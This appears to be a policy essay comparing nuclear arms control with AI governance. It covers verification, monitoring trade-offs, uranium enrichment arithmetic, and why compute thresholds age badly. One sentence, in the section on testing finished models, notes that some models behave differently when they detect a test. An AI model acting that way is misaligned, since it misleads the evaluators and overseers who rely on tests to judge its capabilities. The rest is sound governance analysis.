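Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear case to advise on AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles, reports and policy briefs, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case, and excluded those that barely engaged with nuclear history, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

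Hatz found that authors often compare AI to nuclear technology in ways that don't depend on the two being closely similar. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they based their plan for deterrence between AI powers on the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Others look for warnings in episodes such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and one of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that rivals will also reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. Other authors use the same period to widen the range of policies that people take seriously, since international control of AI is harder to dismiss as naive if governments once discussed giving up national control of nuclear technology.

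Hatz argues that differences can be informative too, because we learn something by discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But the warnings depend on a similarity in politics, if not in technology. The Baruch Plan's failure matters for AI only if governments still distrust offers from a rival that is ahead. Using nuclear history to widen the range of policies considered requires much less similarity, since the history only has to show that someone once proposed an idea.

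The number of works also does not measure how useful the comparison is, because Hatz's criteria would have excluded an author who studied the nuclear record and concluded that it offered nothing to recommend. Her review shows how researchers use the comparison when they find a use for it.

### Inspecting a country and checking a rival

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) exempts verification from his criticism of the wider analogy. They distinguish IAEA safeguards from arms control verification, and say that writers on AI often move freely between the two. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, whereas in arms control, countries that have agreed to limit their weapons check one another. The methods vary with the agreement. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of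 500 to 5,500 kilometers, allowed very intrusive inspections, while a global network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests from a distance.

AI proposals easily blur two problems because one data center can raise both. An inspector might want to know whether a company is using its chips for a forbidden purpose, while a rival government might want to know whether the whole country, including its military programs, is keeping to an agreed limit. Shavit, for instance, cites the NPT in support of a system that could let the United States check how Chinese companies use their chips.

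The NPT is a poor precedent for an agreement between the United States and China on training runs, because it has never required either country to let the IAEA limit or inspect its enrichment for weapons. Such an agreement would have more in common with the Cold War missile treaties, in which each side had to open military sites to its main adversary.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared the records of nonproliferation treaties, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. The test-ban sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But few governments have seriously tested the other systems. Under the three missile treaties with extensive inspections, the only allegation of a serious secret violation was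 the US accusation that Russia was developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. The Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, has rarely faced a state that was trying to hide a weapons program.

Earlier nuclear safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker partly blames the negotiators' assumptions that national intelligence agencies would find hidden plants and that most countries could not build a complete fuel cycle alone. The negotiators also gave the IAEA too little room to adapt, so each state had to ratify the Additional Protocol separately. He therefore recommends that governments start with a limited AI oversight system whose powers they can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles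 before long-range ones.

Baker is conditionally optimistic about AI. For each likely obstacle, he looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one as hard. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear missiles. Companies may fear for their secrets, but nuclear companies had the same fear and still admitted inspectors. He argues that if engineers can develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, the remaining problems will be no worse than those governments have already managed.

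Those engineering conditions are hard to meet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict AI and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and on-chip counters that record a chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips.

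Ansari also borrows a standard of success from the IAEA. Treaty hardware would not have to be unbreakable, as long as it revealed tampering. This standard applies to a chip as well as to a container of uranium. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* takes a similar approach, examining the agency's tools one by one so that a reader can accept one and reject another.

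### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that two rivals could often save money by agreeing not to arm, and that inspections could show whether they kept their word. They argue that such agreements are still rare because inspections reveal more than compliance. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

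They describe this trade-off with a mathematical model in which one state may secretly arm and the other may monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough that the first state expects no gain from cheating. Suppose a round of secret work costs 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 30 units. Before counting the risk of being caught, the state can expect to gain 2 units (0.1 × 30 − 1). If the other state finds out, the cheat loses a deal worth 10 units. A finished weapon always becomes known, so the chance of losing the deal is 0.1 + 0.9*p*, where *p* is the chance that monitors catch work that has not yet succeeded. The expected loss, 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*), cancels the expected gain when *p* is about 11 percent. If the weapon were worth 60 units, *p* would have to be about 44 percent.

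Monitoring can also reveal so much that the monitoring state will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the monitored state, and sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which obstructed inspectors after 1991 even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. It feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow its government.

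By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, enrichment is a relatively good target for arms control because the plants are typically large and few, and they produce material slowly. A ban on turning the material into weapons would be harder to check, because a state could do that work quickly at any of its military bases. The same reasoning favors monitoring large training runs over searching for every military use of a finished model.

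The model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, suggests that cryptography could bring AI monitoring closer to this than nuclear inspections have come. A government could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to a rival that the result was correct, without showing the data. But the model assumes that the monitoring state can reward its rival for restraint with a better settlement of their other disputes. A country that expected a permanent lead in AI might want more in return for restraint than anyone could offer.

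### Between missile silos and fermenters

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines attempts to control 24 military technologies, including early firearms, warships and drones. It considers how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

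| | Few, specialized uses | Many uses across the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Production of weapons-usable nuclear material: agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

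Governments could tolerate inspectors inside their enrichment plants because a visit reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries. Vaynman and Volpe place AI with drones and cyber weapons in what they call the "dead zone", because they expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike and both armies and companies to use them for almost everything. They suggest that governments regulate how countries use AI instead of what AI they possess, although this means responding only after harm has occurred.

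The paper's conclusion about AI is a prediction from its theory, since AI is not among the 24 technologies it studies. The paper also excludes components, such as microprocessors, and methods of production, which are closer to what compute oversight would cover. Its test of whether civilian and military uses look alike matters less for a rule based on the size of a training run. Such a rule would apply to both a company's chatbot and an army's targeting system, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart.

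The military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s, the nuclear missiles were in underground silos. The United States could recognize them from space and stopped demanding inspections.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centers somewhere between missile silos and fermenters, the tanks that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster of chips is easier to monitor than a fermenter because it needs power, cooling and a specialized supply chain. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at the same time. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing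 power and where the bottlenecks are.

Daley calls the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, while the winner of an AI race might hope for a lasting monopoly. He therefore considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and allow them to be monitored. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing.

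Even this agreement could run into trouble, because the obstacles reinforce one another. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, since software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless records. This is a serious problem for Baker's argument, which shows that governments have overcome each obstacle somewhere but not that they could overcome all of them together.

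Daley's proposed remedy is monitoring that lets the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Even if it did, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

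### What would count against the comparison

Hatz's defense of the analogy counts a nuclear policy as a lesson whether or not it suits AI, so no result could show that the comparison is useless. A stricter test is whether the comparison tells policymakers something they could not easily have learned without it. They don't need nuclear history to know that model weights can be copied. Baker's account of why negotiators left secret facilities largely unchecked does better on this test, because it concerns mistakes that technical knowledge alone would not have prevented.

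The comparison also fails as a guide when the same event supports opposite advice. In Hatz's review, the Baruch Plan appears both as a warning about international control and as encouragement to propose it. Someone drafting an AI treaty would have to choose between those lessons for other reasons, such as what China would accept today.

The borrowed theories are easier to test because they make predictions. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that governments will be more willing to accept monitoring if it reveals few other secrets. If the United States and China both wanted an agreement but still refused a check that demonstrably protected their data, the theory would be missing the main obstacle. Vaynman and Volpe's prediction would be wrong if governments agreed to limit military AI and allowed effective inspections.

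However, these theories do not depend on enrichment in particular. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent for AI in one respect, because chemicals have many commercial uses and companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses data to measure how intensive verification is across arms control agreements. Lessons that rest more on such comparisons depend less on whether AI resembles uranium.

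An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US think tank, rejects even the borrowed methods. It argues that counting and capping suit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. Daley's proposal partly avoids this objection because it requires countries to declare large training runs but does not cap them. But he concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If either government expects to gain more from surprise than from warning, better monitoring will not bring it into an agreement.

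## Whether danger begins at a fixed quantity

Daley's proposed agreement would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size, so negotiators would have to choose a number of FLOP. The IAEA made a similar choice for uranium in the 1970s and still uses the result, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. That figure is partly a convention, but the physics behind it is fixed, while the relation between compute and what a model can do changes constantly.

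### Critical mass

Each uranium-235 nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons. Some escape through the surface of the metal, and others are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. A chain reaction grows only if each fission, or splitting of a nucleus, causes more than one other on average. If so many neutrons escape that 100 fissions cause only 50 more, those 50 cause 25, and the reaction soon dies out. If each fission instead caused two others, the reaction would split about a kilogram of uranium in 80 steps.

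The critical mass is the amount of material at which each fission causes exactly one more. *Lessons from Iraq* (2017), from the American energy research group RMI, gives it as 49 kilograms of uranium-235 for a bare metal sphere enriched to 93.5 percent. A sphere with a tenth of the metal has a little under half the radius, so neutrons reach the surface sooner and a far larger share escapes. It produces no nuclear explosion, rather than one a tenth as large. Weapon designers can lower the critical mass by reflecting neutrons back into the metal or compressing it, but every design has a minimum.

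The concentration of uranium-235 also matters, because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons without sustaining the reaction. *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983) describes the critical mass of uranium metal below 10 percent enrichment as "essentially infinite". Above that level, the critical mass drops rapidly. Ordinary reactor fuel will not explode like a bomb in any quantity unless someone enriches it further.

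### The work needed for one significant quantity

The formula for separative work uses the masses and concentrations of the feed (the uranium that enters the plant), the enriched product and the tails:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and the lower-case letters are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is the "value function", which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope.

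Uranium enriched to 90 percent that contains the IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235 weighs 25 / 0.9, or 27.8 kilograms (P). The uranium-235 concentration is 90 percent in this product (p), 0.711 percent in the natural uranium feed (f) and 0.3 percent in the tails (t). The feed must contain as much uranium-235 as the product and tails combined, so it weighs P × (p − t) / (f − t), or about 6,060 kilograms. The tails weigh about 6,035 kilograms. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by the corresponding mass and subtracting the feed's total gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,400 separative work units (SWU).

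A machine that performs 5 SWU a year would need more than a thousand years for this, so finishing in one year would take about 1,070 machines. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, gives a similar number, about 1,000 Pakistani P-2 centrifuges. His figure is slightly lower because he counts 25 kilograms of enriched uranium, which contains only 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235.

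A state needs fewer centrifuges if each one is better. A modern commercial centrifuge can perform 50 SWU a year, according to Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), so about 110 could do the same job. Better centrifuges don't reduce the separative work itself, which depends on the starting material and the tails the operator chooses. Leaving 0.2 percent uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3 percent raises the work to about 6,300 SWU and cuts the natural uranium needed from 6.1 to 4.9 tonnes. Starting with enriched uranium leaves less work to do. Neither is a technical advance that could make the figure obsolete, and the same calculation would have given the same answer in 1945.

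### A line that inspectors can measure

Inspectors can also measure the enrichment level directly. A laboratory instrument sorts the atoms in a small sample by mass and counts the two isotopes. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. A verified sample of its product enriched to 20 percent would have shown a violation, whatever Iran said about its intentions.

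The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that operators could switch from reactor fuel to bomb material by connecting the same machines differently. When the paper was written, inspectors could confirm that Iran's Natanz plant was not producing highly enriched uranium, but nobody could rule out that Iran would later use the machines to make it.

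In the blog post *Governability-By-Design*, C.K. (2025) calls the gap between civilian and weapons enrichment a "happy accident". If power stations had needed the same material as bombs, inspectors would have had to examine much more closely what each country did with its uranium. It is hard to know how history would have gone, but the gap clearly reduces the number of ambiguous samples.

The legal limit for low-enriched uranium differs somewhat from the one physics alone would suggest. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the 20 percent limit to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States wanted to export small research reactors without exporting the means to build a bomb. Hafstad considered uranium enriched to 10 percent or less safe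 in any quantity. He allowed up to 20 percent because a lower limit would have made the reactors perform worse, but on the condition that no country hold more than about 31 kilograms at that level.

The limit on quantity did not last, because a single reactor of a popular American type held 20 to 30 kilograms of such fuel, and a country would exceed the limit when it refueled. In 1958 the United States also dropped the enrichment limit for exports and began selling weapon-grade fuel. Policymakers later brought back the 20 percent threshold without the limit on quantity.

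That history matters again because many new reactor designs would use uranium enriched to 10 to 20 percent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, this fuel has caused little alarm because it falls below the legal threshold for highly enriched uranium. An analysis in *Science*, which the organization publicized, challenges the assumption that such fuel is little cause for alarm by examining how much of it would be enough for a weapon. At higher enrichment, Holdren points out that 60 percent uranium can make a powerful bomb without further enrichment, though the bomb would be heavier or weaker than one made with 93 percent uranium.

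Uranium becomes gradually more useful for weapons between 10 and 90 percent enrichment, and governments chose a threshold within that range. They could argue about the choice for 70 years because the relationship between enrichment and usefulness for weapons did not change.

### Why training has no critical mass

Researchers describe the effect of compute on a language model with a scaling law. A simple version is

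L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants k and α from experiments.

If α is 0.15, which is close to published estimates for language models, doubling the compute reduces the avoidable part of the error by about 10 percent, whether the run starts at 10^23 FLOP or 10^26. Halving the avoidable error takes about 100 times the compute. A developer with a tenth of the compute still gets a working model, but its avoidable error is about 41 percent higher. The curve has no point below which training produces nothing, and it continues smoothly through 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the thresholds in the European and Californian laws.

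A low loss is not itself dangerous. The same number of operations could produce a general chatbot, a translation system or a model that designs proteins, and officials could not tell them apart from the count. President Biden's 2023 order partly addressed this by setting a separate, much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. To apply that rule, officials would have had to know what data the developer used, whereas an inspector with a uranium sample does not need comparable information about the plant's history.

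The closest equivalent to sampling uranium is testing the finished model, but the test is much harder to interpret. Once a laboratory has a uranium sample, it can measure the proportion of uranium-235 without the owner's cooperation. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

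### How a compute threshold becomes outdated

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C FLOP will take C / g^t after t years. The following table applies this formula to a run of 10^26 FLOP and compares the result with the uranium calculation.

| Years later | FLOP needed at 3 times yearly gains | FLOP needed at 6 times yearly gains | SWU for 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 percent |
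|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 5,400 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 5,400 |

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need about 290 days for the original run. Three years later, the same chips could match its result in 11 days at the slower rate of progress and in 32 hours at the faster one. A developer would not have to report either of these shorter runs under a rule that begins at 10^26 FLOP. If the separative work required had fallen by a factor of three each year, a state would need only 40 of the original 1,070 centrifuges after three years.

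Faster chips resemble better centrifuges, since both let an operator finish the same work with fewer machines. Algorithmic progress, by contrast, reduces the work itself, and enrichment has no counterpart to that.

The threefold rate is near the middle of several estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). One estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute required for a fixed performance in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, halved every 8.4 months, which is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. An older estimate for image recognition is a halving every 9 months. A third estimate is based on the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the gain from better algorithms was 3.2-fold a year.

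The averages of these estimates agree more closely than their ranges. For language models, the 95 percent interval for the time it takes the compute required for the same performance to halve is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over three years, that compute would fall by a factor of almost 6 at the slow end and 256 at the fast end. Matching the capability of a 10^26 FLOP run would then take between 3.9 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can't reliably correct for this by writing a fixed annual reduction into law.

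Progress has also been less steady than the average implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network that processes text in sequence, with the transformer, which can compare many parts of a text at once. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A threshold might therefore remain useful for several years and then quickly become outdated after one discovery.

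The same paper found that the gains depend on scale. It estimates a total improvement of about 3,360 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times over ten years. For runs of around 10^16 FLOP, it suggests that algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20 times, less than hardware improved over a similar period. This somewhat favors compute oversight, because if the best new methods mainly help developers with large clusters, a small group cannot count on them to reproduce a leading model with little compute. But runs of 10^16 FLOP are ten billion times smaller than those the laws cover, and the result is weak evidence about what a group with 10^24 FLOP could do.

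Measurements of individual models are even less consistent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and looks for those that match earlier models with less compute, or exceed them with a similar amount. On the second measure, its estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, with a median of about 0.4. It also warns against extrapolating a fivefold saving in one month to a whole year, which would give an annual efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

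Governments can revise their thresholds. The European Commission may change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California has ordered annual reviews of its definitions. Lowering a threshold keeps a given capability under the rule, but it also covers more companies every year, including many whose models are far behind the leaders. If governments instead raise it to keep the number of regulated companies small, they exempt capabilities that officials considered worth watching a few years earlier.

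Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend the thresholds only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. They would decide what precautions to require after other tests. This helps a regulator who wants early notice of new capabilities, since the first model to reach a new level has usually used a great deal of compute, but it does not help an inspector who wants to stop a known capability from spreading, because later developers can reach it with less compute than the threshold.

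### Compute outside the main training run

Training compute no longer reliably tracks capability, even among the newest models. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind major models, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published either figure. If the estimate is right, a law based on training compute would have treated GPT-5 as less of a concern than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

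Epoch AI attributed the drop to a change in how OpenAI used its compute. Developers had found that they could get large improvements from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and software adjusts the model to favor whatever led to success. Applying this to a smaller model was quicker than pretraining a larger one. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, because developers would soon use more compute for reinforcement learning too. The case shows that total compute can fall while capability rises, but not that compute has stopped mattering.

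California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later modifications along with that of the original training run, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving compute from one stage to the other. But it counts every operation equally, even though the two stages may improve a model at very different rates.

Inference is harder to include in a compute threshold. A language model uses roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers, it needs 2 × 10^16. The extra reasoning may let the model solve a problem it otherwise could not, but its training compute stays the same. An owner can also run many copies or let one work for days.

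Uranium that an inspector measures at 4 percent enrichment and seals in a container will still be at 4 percent next year. The owner of a trained model, however, can make it more capable after its training compute has been counted, by giving it more time, better instructions or software tools.

### The nuclear figure is a convention too

Defenders of compute thresholds can point out that the IAEA's number is also open to dispute. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that, contrary to two common readings, the significant quantity is neither the minimum amount of material for a bomb nor simply the amount in a typical bomb. Other bodies make different assumptions and use different numbers. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure.

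Cochran and Paine called the IAEA's values "technically indefensible" in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They wanted an eightfold reduction, to 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium. They argued that the IAEA was wrong to assume that only established nuclear powers could build a bomb with much less material than its values, because enough design information had become public for other states to do so. They also thought it imprudent to raise the values to allow for manufacturing losses, because a state could recover part of the lost material.

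In their example of a plutonium fuel factory, about 15 kilograms of plutonium get stuck in the equipment each year, and the operator can measure that amount to within 10 percent. After five years, the uncertainty is 7.5 kilograms, close to the IAEA's limit of 8. With a limit of 1 kilogram, inspectors would have to demand a shutdown and full clean-out within the first year.

The significant quantities reflect inspection budgets as well as the amount of material needed for a bomb, which helps explain why they have not changed. Moore calculates that halving the figure for plutonium would require inspecting about twice as often, which makes any change politically difficult for an agency that is short of money. Cochran and Paine reported that officials defended the higher values partly by citing budgets and the inability of some plants to meet a stricter standard.

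Cochran and Paine's lower estimate for uranium weakens any claim that nuclear oversight rests on an exact physical threshold, but the comparison with AI still holds. If they are right, one bomb's worth takes about 640 SWU instead of 5,400, or 130 of the older centrifuges instead of 1,070. The IAEA could correct its threshold once. If AI efficiency triples each year, a compute threshold would have to fall by the same factor of eight in less than two years, and then keep falling.

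Defenders can also reply that danger from uranium increases with quantity, as danger from AI may increase with compute. According to FAS, a plant that fuels one power reactor could instead produce enough highly enriched uranium for about 20 bombs a year. The 25-kilogram figure marks roughly where the first bomb becomes possible, but a country with 20 bombs is more dangerous because it can survive the loss of some and threaten more targets. Since each further bomb takes about the same amount of work, an analyst can use a plant's capacity to estimate how many bombs it could supply each year, but nobody can estimate harm from a data center's capacity in this way.

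Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, treat a country's first bomb as a sudden change in its political position and AI as a gradual advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues partly disagree. They expect a country's economic power to grow gradually with the capability of its models and the number of chips it has to run them. But they also describe a "strategic monopoly", in which AI helps one state develop weapons or defenses that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent, such as a system that reveals the location of every nuclear submarine.

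An advantage of that kind would have a threshold, because a rival can still retaliate if most of its submarines stay hidden. But the threshold would be in what the technology can do. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give the number of FLOP needed to reach it, and better algorithms would lower any such number.

### Thresholds in capability

Several AI developers have already written safety policies around capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before stricter precautions apply. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defined two levels without mentioning FLOP. Its "High" level in biology covered models that could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. The higher level, "Critical", concerned models that could open new routes to severe harm.

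Such policies assume that dangerous abilities arrive at levels people can recognize. This can be true even if the scaling law is smooth. Suppose an attack requires 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 90 percent of the time will succeed in about 0.5 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed in about 61 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent, in about 95 percent. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore turn a nearly useless assistant into a dangerous one fairly quickly.

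Researchers disagree about whether this happens often. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Both findings can matter for safety. Partial credit better shows how a model is progressing, but an attacker whose plan needs every step gains nothing by completing only most of them.

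Developers have had trouble telling whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, though it had not confirmed this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. A laboratory that measured uranium at between 15 and 25 percent could narrow the range by taking another sample, but reducing uncertainty about a model may require months of trials comparing people who use it with people who do not.

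The caution in both cases was sensible, and the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity is similarly cautious. But the IAEA makes that judgment once for a substance and then weighs it, while a developer has to judge every new model, and sometimes has to judge an old one again after users find a better way to run it.

Researchers could resolve much of this with better data. They would need to choose a set of dangerous tasks, keep them secret so that developers could not train on them, and fix the amount of inference compute each model may use. Each year they would find the smallest training run that produces a model able to pass. If the compute used in that run stayed within a factor of two for five years, a compute threshold could serve much as the significant quantity does. If it fell by a factor of three every year, a fixed threshold for those tasks would be out of date almost as soon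 as it became law. Present estimates are not enough to settle this because they measure general performance, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly than average.

To find out whether such skills arrive suddenly, researchers would have to test many closely spaced versions of models from several developers, in trials that compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. If the skills jumped at about the same level of general ability in each series, that would justify a threshold based on capability. If they rose gradually, governments would have to pick a threshold somewhere along the rise, as Hafstad did in 1954, but the relationship between ability and danger would keep changing. Most of the intermediate versions and exact compute figures needed for either study belong to the developers.

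## Whether there is a stock of material to count

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to yellowcake in their diagram, but correct this in a footnote, comparing the chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. The correction affects what an inspector could count, because nuclear safeguards track uranium more than the machines that enrich it.

| Enrichment | AI training | Difference |
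|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Chip | Chips have many other uses |
| Enrichment plant | Data center | One data center may serve thousands of customers |
| Separative work (SWU) | Operations (FLOP) | Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed |
| Uranium feed | Training data | Developers can copy data and use it again |
| Enriched uranium | Weights | Owners can copy weights |
| Tails | None | Training leaves no depleted remainder |

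AI training has no material that behaves like uranium. An enrichment plant sorts the atoms in its feed without creating any uranium-235, and the atoms decay so slowly that the loss is negligible. Every atom that enters the plant must therefore either leave or still be inside. By contrast, a developer who trains a model on 10 trillion fragments of text still has all of the text afterward and can train another model on it.

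### Balancing the books

Inspectors use the conservation of uranium to check an operator's records, a method known as material accountancy. The operator measures everything in the plant at the beginning and end of a period, usually a year, and records what arrives and leaves in between. The "material unaccounted for", or MUF, is

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is what the operator added, Y is what the operator removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Inspectors work out the balance once for all uranium and once for uranium-235 alone.

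*Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) describes a model plant with a capacity of 3 million separative work units (SWU) a year. Its yearly feed contains about 38,000 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 21,000 leave in the product and 17,000 in the tails. If the plant holds 1,000 kilograms at the start of the year and the operator finds 960 at the end, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1,000 + 38,000 − 38,000 − 960, or 40 kilograms.

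Every scale and instrument is slightly inaccurate, so that gap is not evidence of theft. The IAEA expects a typical error of 0.2 percent at a plant of this kind, or 76 kilograms here. It treats a gap of three times that amount, 228 kilograms, as a sign of diversion. If an operator took 228 kilograms, this test would have an even chance of missing it, although that is about three significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. At a plant three times as large, the typical error alone is almost three significant quantities.

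Operators can also cheat without creating a gap in the books. If a plant secretly took in extra uranium, enriched it and removed both the product and the tails, the books would still balance because none of that uranium was recorded. The IAEA responded with inspections at random times and a "mailbox", in which operators file reports before they know whether inspectors are coming. The approach proved practical in a field trial at a German centrifuge plant.

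Accountancy therefore cannot protect a large plant by itself, and Boyer and colleagues want instruments that monitor the process continuously, as well as cameras and seals. But accountancy does give inspectors a figure they can check again later.

### Work stored in uranium

An operator with a stock of enriched uranium also doesn't have to repeat the work that went into enriching it. The following table uses the separative work formula to show how much further work the operator needs to produce one significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, at 90 percent enrichment from each of four starting materials. After the first row, the tails are as enriched as the starting material in the row above, so the operator could feed them back into an earlier step.

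| Starting enrichment | Tails | Feed needed | Further work | Share of the work from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 0.3 percent | 6,060 kg | 5,400 SWU | 100 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.711 percent | 580 kg | 1,200 SWU | 22 percent |
| 20 percent | 5 percent | 157 kg | 260 SWU | 5 percent |
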